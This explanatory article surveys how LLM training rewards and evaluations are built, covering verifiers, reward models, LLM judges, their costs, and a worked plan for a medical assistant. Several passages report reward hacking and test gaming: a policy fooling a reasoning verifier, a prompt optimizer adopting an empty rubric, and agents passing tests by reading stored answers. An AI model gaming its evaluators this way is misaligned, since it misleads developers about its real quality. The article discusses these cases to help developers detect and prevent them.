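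Rules alone are too strict for some subjects. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), StepFun reports using rules for logic, code and instruction following, but model-based verifiers for science and mathematics. Over 450 training steps, the model-based verifiers led to results 2.0% better on average than the rule-based Math-Verify did. For models that carry out tasks with software tools, *AgentOmnia* (2026) uses an LLM judge when a rule-based check fails to run.

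A developer doesn't always need the most accurate verifier. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training can work despite erroneous rewards, which agrees with earlier results on random verifier errors. But it warns that rewards from rubrics depend strongly on the verifier's quality. Paying for a better verifier is therefore probably more worthwhile for rubric grading than for maths problems with numerical answers.

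### Rewarding open-ended conversation

Developers agree less about how to reward conversation. *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI, combines rules, generative reward models and "outcome reward models" so that each offsets the others' weaknesses. The outcome reward models appear to be ordinary reward models that return only a score. According to the paper, their scores vary little and make training efficient, but a policy can exploit them more easily. Generative reward models resist exploitation better but give less consistent scores. Rules are precise but cover only what a programmer can define exactly.

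StepFun uses a pairwise generative model that compares each response with a fixed one and outputs its confidence that the new response wins. The team converts this confidence into a Bradley-Terry win rate and uses that as the reward. A length penalty lowers the confidence for longer responses. Responses with invented citations, overconfident claims or mixed languages get no reward, regardless of the comparison.

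In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek reports that it has dropped conventional reward models. It still uses rules and test cases to reward tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, the policy itself acts as a generative reward model, grading responses with rubrics, and it is trained as a judge alongside its other work. DeepSeek says that the model's own reasoning makes the scores robust and that the method needs few human labels. One obvious risk is that if the policy wrongly answers that there are 9 primes below 30, it may also approve that answer as a judge.

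For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA trained a separate judge from a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and gave it written principles on topics such as safety and the assistant's identity. The earlier Nano model shows why developers should track length as well as reward. Its responses grew quickly during training, mostly in the written reasoning, which the judge was not given. NVIDIA added a bonus for responses that were shorter than others to the same prompt, and reports that this cut verbosity by 30% without lowering accuracy.

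These reports are good evidence of what developers do but weaker evidence that their choices are best. StepFun separately tested two of its choices, the science verifiers and a second model that lowers the judge's reward during training when the judge reaches the right verdict by faulty reasoning. Adding the second model improved results by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark, but StepFun ran both tests on its own internal model. GLM-5's developers and DeepSeek give no figures alongside their claims about robustness.

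Outsiders have tested parts of these recipes but not whole ones. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that companies often document their use of rubrics only partially. In experiments by Huang, Zeng and colleagues, a policy learned to fool a verifier that reasoned in writing, which casts some doubt on the claim that written assessments prevent exploitation. However, that verifier judged against reference answers, which a reward model doesn't have.

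Even detailed training recipes rarely isolate the effect of each part. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) criticizes most recipes for reporting only the combined effect of a mixture of datasets. It reports results for copies of an NVIDIA model, each trained on a single dataset. Training on programming tasks raised the score on SWE-bench Pro V2, a programming test, from 86.9% to 92.1%. A similar experiment that changed only the evaluator would show much more about evaluators than another complete recipe.

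### Picking responses and comparing versions

A reward model is a natural choice for best-of-n, but if a response is a program, running it gives better evidence than any score. For maths problems without a reference, a model can also read several solutions together and choose one. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano to do this, using examples in which other models compared solutions and explained their choice. With any of these methods, people or an independent judge should grade the selected responses at several values of n, since quality can fall when n gets too large.

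A developer comparing two versions of a model should look at the results for each kind of task as well as the overall result. DeepSeek compared V4 with its predecessor, V3.2, on questions that require a web search. V4 won clearly overall, and its lead was largest when users wanted a single fact or a plan. V3.2 remained competitive when users asked for comparisons or recommendations.

Small tests can also look more decisive than they are. In DeepSeek's blind comparison of V4 with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 professional tasks in Chinese, annotators rated V4 as winning or tying 63% of the time. With 30 tasks, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points. Counting ties with wins also raises the figure, because two equal models that tied on a quarter of tasks would each score 62.5%.

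### Facts, creative writing and live systems

Preferences are a poor guide to factual accuracy. In DeepSeek's tests, its V4 model beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 62.7% of comparisons on everyday Chinese writing and lost 34.1%. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short factual questions with reference answers, V4 got 57.9% right and Gemini 75.6%. Choosing by the writing results alone would therefore favor the model that answered fewer of the factual questions correctly. To check longer answers written from documents, a judge needs those documents rather than a short reference.

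Creative writing should be judged by comparison, but one overall verdict can hide a trade-off. DeepSeek asked separately which text followed the instructions better and which was better written. V4 beat Gemini 60.0% of the time on instructions and 77.5% on writing. On the hardest prompts, it won 45.9% of comparisons with Claude Opus 4.5 and lost 52.0%. LLM judges did little better than chance on WritingPreferenceBench, so a developer should use them only to screen drafts and let readers make the final choice. GLM-5's developers included human-written responses in training because models that learn only from model-written text tend to become wordy and formulaic.

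A live system gets new questions that nobody has written references for. Huyen points out that LLM judges suit this setting because they can work without labels. They can also block bad responses before users see them, but this adds delay and cost. If the same model writes a response and then checks it on three criteria with separate prompts, each response takes four calls instead of one.

Developers can save money by checking only a random sample of responses, which estimates the failure rate but catches few failures. Suppose a system sends 100,000 responses a day and 1% are bad. A perfect judge that checks a random 5% of the responses finds about 50 bad ones and leaves about 950 undetected. Developers therefore need a cheap check on every response when the risks are serious.

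The judge must also stay the same over time. Huyen imagines an application whose coherence score rises from 90% to 92% in a month. The application may have improved, or a colleague may have fixed a typo in the judge's prompt and made the judge more lenient. If a developer has to change the judge, they can run the old and new versions on the same stored responses to see how much of the difference in scores comes from the judge.

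### What the evaluators cost

The following table estimates the computation needed to grade 16 responses to one prompt, assuming that each written assessment is 500 tokens long and so takes about 500 forward passes.

| Method | Judgments | Passes through the model |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 16 | 16 |
| Written assessment of each response | 16 | 8,000 |
| Written comparison of each response with the next | 16 | 8,000 |
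| Written comparison of every pair | 120 | 60,000 |
| Every pair in both orders | 240 | 120,000 |

These figures are only a rough guide, because a pass that reads a whole response takes more arithmetic than a pass that writes one token, and the amount also depends on model size. Even so, the difference is large enough to affect how developers train models. *AgentOmnia* calls computing written rewards a main bottleneck.

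The third row is NVIDIA's solution for Nemotron 3 Nano. It arranges the 16 responses in a circle and compares each with the next, so every response appears once in first position and once in second. With 128 prompts in each training step, this takes 2,048 comparisons instead of the 15,360 needed to compare every pair, but each response is compared with only two others. A later NVIDIA report, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), uses the same kind of judge but compares every pair to get a better training signal. StepFun's fixed opponent also requires only one comparison per response, but it mustn't be too weak.

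A small experiment can still be cheap. In *Autorubric* (2026), a Gemini model graded responses against rubrics during 50 training steps for about $12. Each step had 32 prompts with 8 responses each, so grading the 12,800 responses cost about a tenth of a cent per response. The $12 doesn't include the experts' time writing the rubrics, which came from an existing dataset.

Human time is often the largest cost. Krumdick and colleagues needed about an hour to write, clean and verify each finance question with its reference answer, so the 160 questions took about 160 hours, or four working weeks for one person. But references can be reused. If a developer tests 20 versions of a model with the same questions, the expert time falls to three minutes per graded response. Human comparisons are harder to reuse for measurement, because every new version produces new responses that nobody has compared.

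### Keeping training and measurement apart

An evaluator can't detect its own mistakes, and training a policy against it makes those mistakes more common. Suppose a reward model approves 65% of a policy's answers, made up of 60% that are good and 5% that are bad but approved by mistake. After training, it approves 82%, made up of 62% that are good and 20% that are bad. The approval rate has risen by 17 points, but the policy has improved by only 2.

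*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes similar failures in systems that rewrite their own prompts. One program was supposed to improve an LLM judge's instructions so that its ratings of code came closer to reference ratings, but it replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output then contained no ratings, so the software filled in a default of 3 out of 5 every time. This default happened to be closer to the reference ratings on average than the judge's real scores, reducing the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the empty rubric. In another case, agents passed every test by reading stored answers, while their true pass rate was 68%. Wahi's test sets are small, with 9 to 100 cases, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

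The simplest precaution is to measure on prompts that training never used. If the training score rises while the score on these prompts doesn't, that is a warning sign, and Wahi's system checks for it automatically. The *Autorubric* experiment set aside a fifth of its prompts and tested the policy on them every five steps. But it also used them to select the best of ten checkpoints, so the chosen checkpoint's score probably includes some luck. A developer who selects a model this way needs a third set of prompts for the final measurement.

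Testing a model on new prompts doesn't help if the evaluator makes the same mistakes on them, so the criteria or the judge should also differ from those used in training. *Rubricon* (2026) trained a model on 1,204 health prompts with automatically written rubrics, then tested it on 500 others with rubrics written by experts. The expert rubrics can reveal gaps in the automatic ones. However, the same Gemini model applied the rubrics in both stages, so a policy that had learned to mislead Gemini could also do well on the final test. DeepSeek separated the training and test evaluators more fully when it trained V4 partly on the model's own judgments and tested it with answer keys and human annotators.

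What a system can see and change during evaluation also matters. In Wahi's system, the part that proposes a change can't apply it or see the final test cases, and a failed mechanical check overrides an LLM judge's approval. Wahi also plants cases that a system can pass only by cheating. For instance, a developer could put a deliberately wrong answer in the answer key. A model that gives exactly that answer has probably seen the key.

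### A plan for a medical assistant

*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists medical question answering among the tasks without automatic verifiers. This is true of most health advice, but some medical questions have an accepted answer, so a team building an assistant can use all three kinds of evaluator.

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that reduces blood clotting, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The reference answer is to avoid ibuprofen unless a doctor advises otherwise, because taking both drugs raises the risk of bleeding. The scores and probabilities below are invented.

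| Response | Reference-based judge | Reward model | Preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "No, the combination can cause bleeding" | Pass | 0.4 | 31% against B |
| B: warm and detailed, but says an occasional tablet is fine | Fail | 1.2 | 69% against A |
| C: same warning as A, with signs of bleeding to watch for and advice to ask a pharmacist about another painkiller | Pass | 1.5 | 57% against B |

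The reference-based judge identifies the dangerous answer, but its scores don't reflect that C is more useful than A. The reward model ranks C first, but if the policy rarely writes answers like C, training will move it from A towards B. The preference model has the same weakness, and if the old and new versions both gave answers like B, it would choose the more appealing one.

The team could proceed as follows:

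1. **References.** Doctors write 200 questions with reference answers and lock them away for the final test. If each takes an hour, as in finance, this costs 200 hours. For training, the team uses existing exam questions with answer keys, and doctors check a sample of the keys.
2. **Training.** A verifier rewards the exam questions. For open questions, the team trains a reward model on doctors' comparisons. A separate check against safety criteria sets the reward to zero if a response contains a dangerous error, so a friendly tone can't make up for it.
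3. **Accuracy test.** A reference-based judge, built on a different model from the one used in training, grades the new version on the 200 locked questions. Doctors review every failure and a sample of the passes.
4. **Comparison.** If accuracy hasn't fallen, a preference model from another developer compares the new version with the current one on 400 unused open questions, in both orders. The margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so a win rate of 53% wouldn't establish an improvement.
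5. **Safety review.** Doctors read 300 randomly chosen answers to open questions. Even if they find no dangerous ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, so a wider release needs a larger review.
6. **Monitoring.** After release, a fixed LLM judge checks every answer for dangerous advice, and doctors grade a random sample each week, including answers that the judge approved.

When doctors find a dangerous answer after release, they write a reference for that question and add it to the training set. They also write a different question about the same risk for the locked test, so the team can check whether the next version has learned the medical point or only that one answer.
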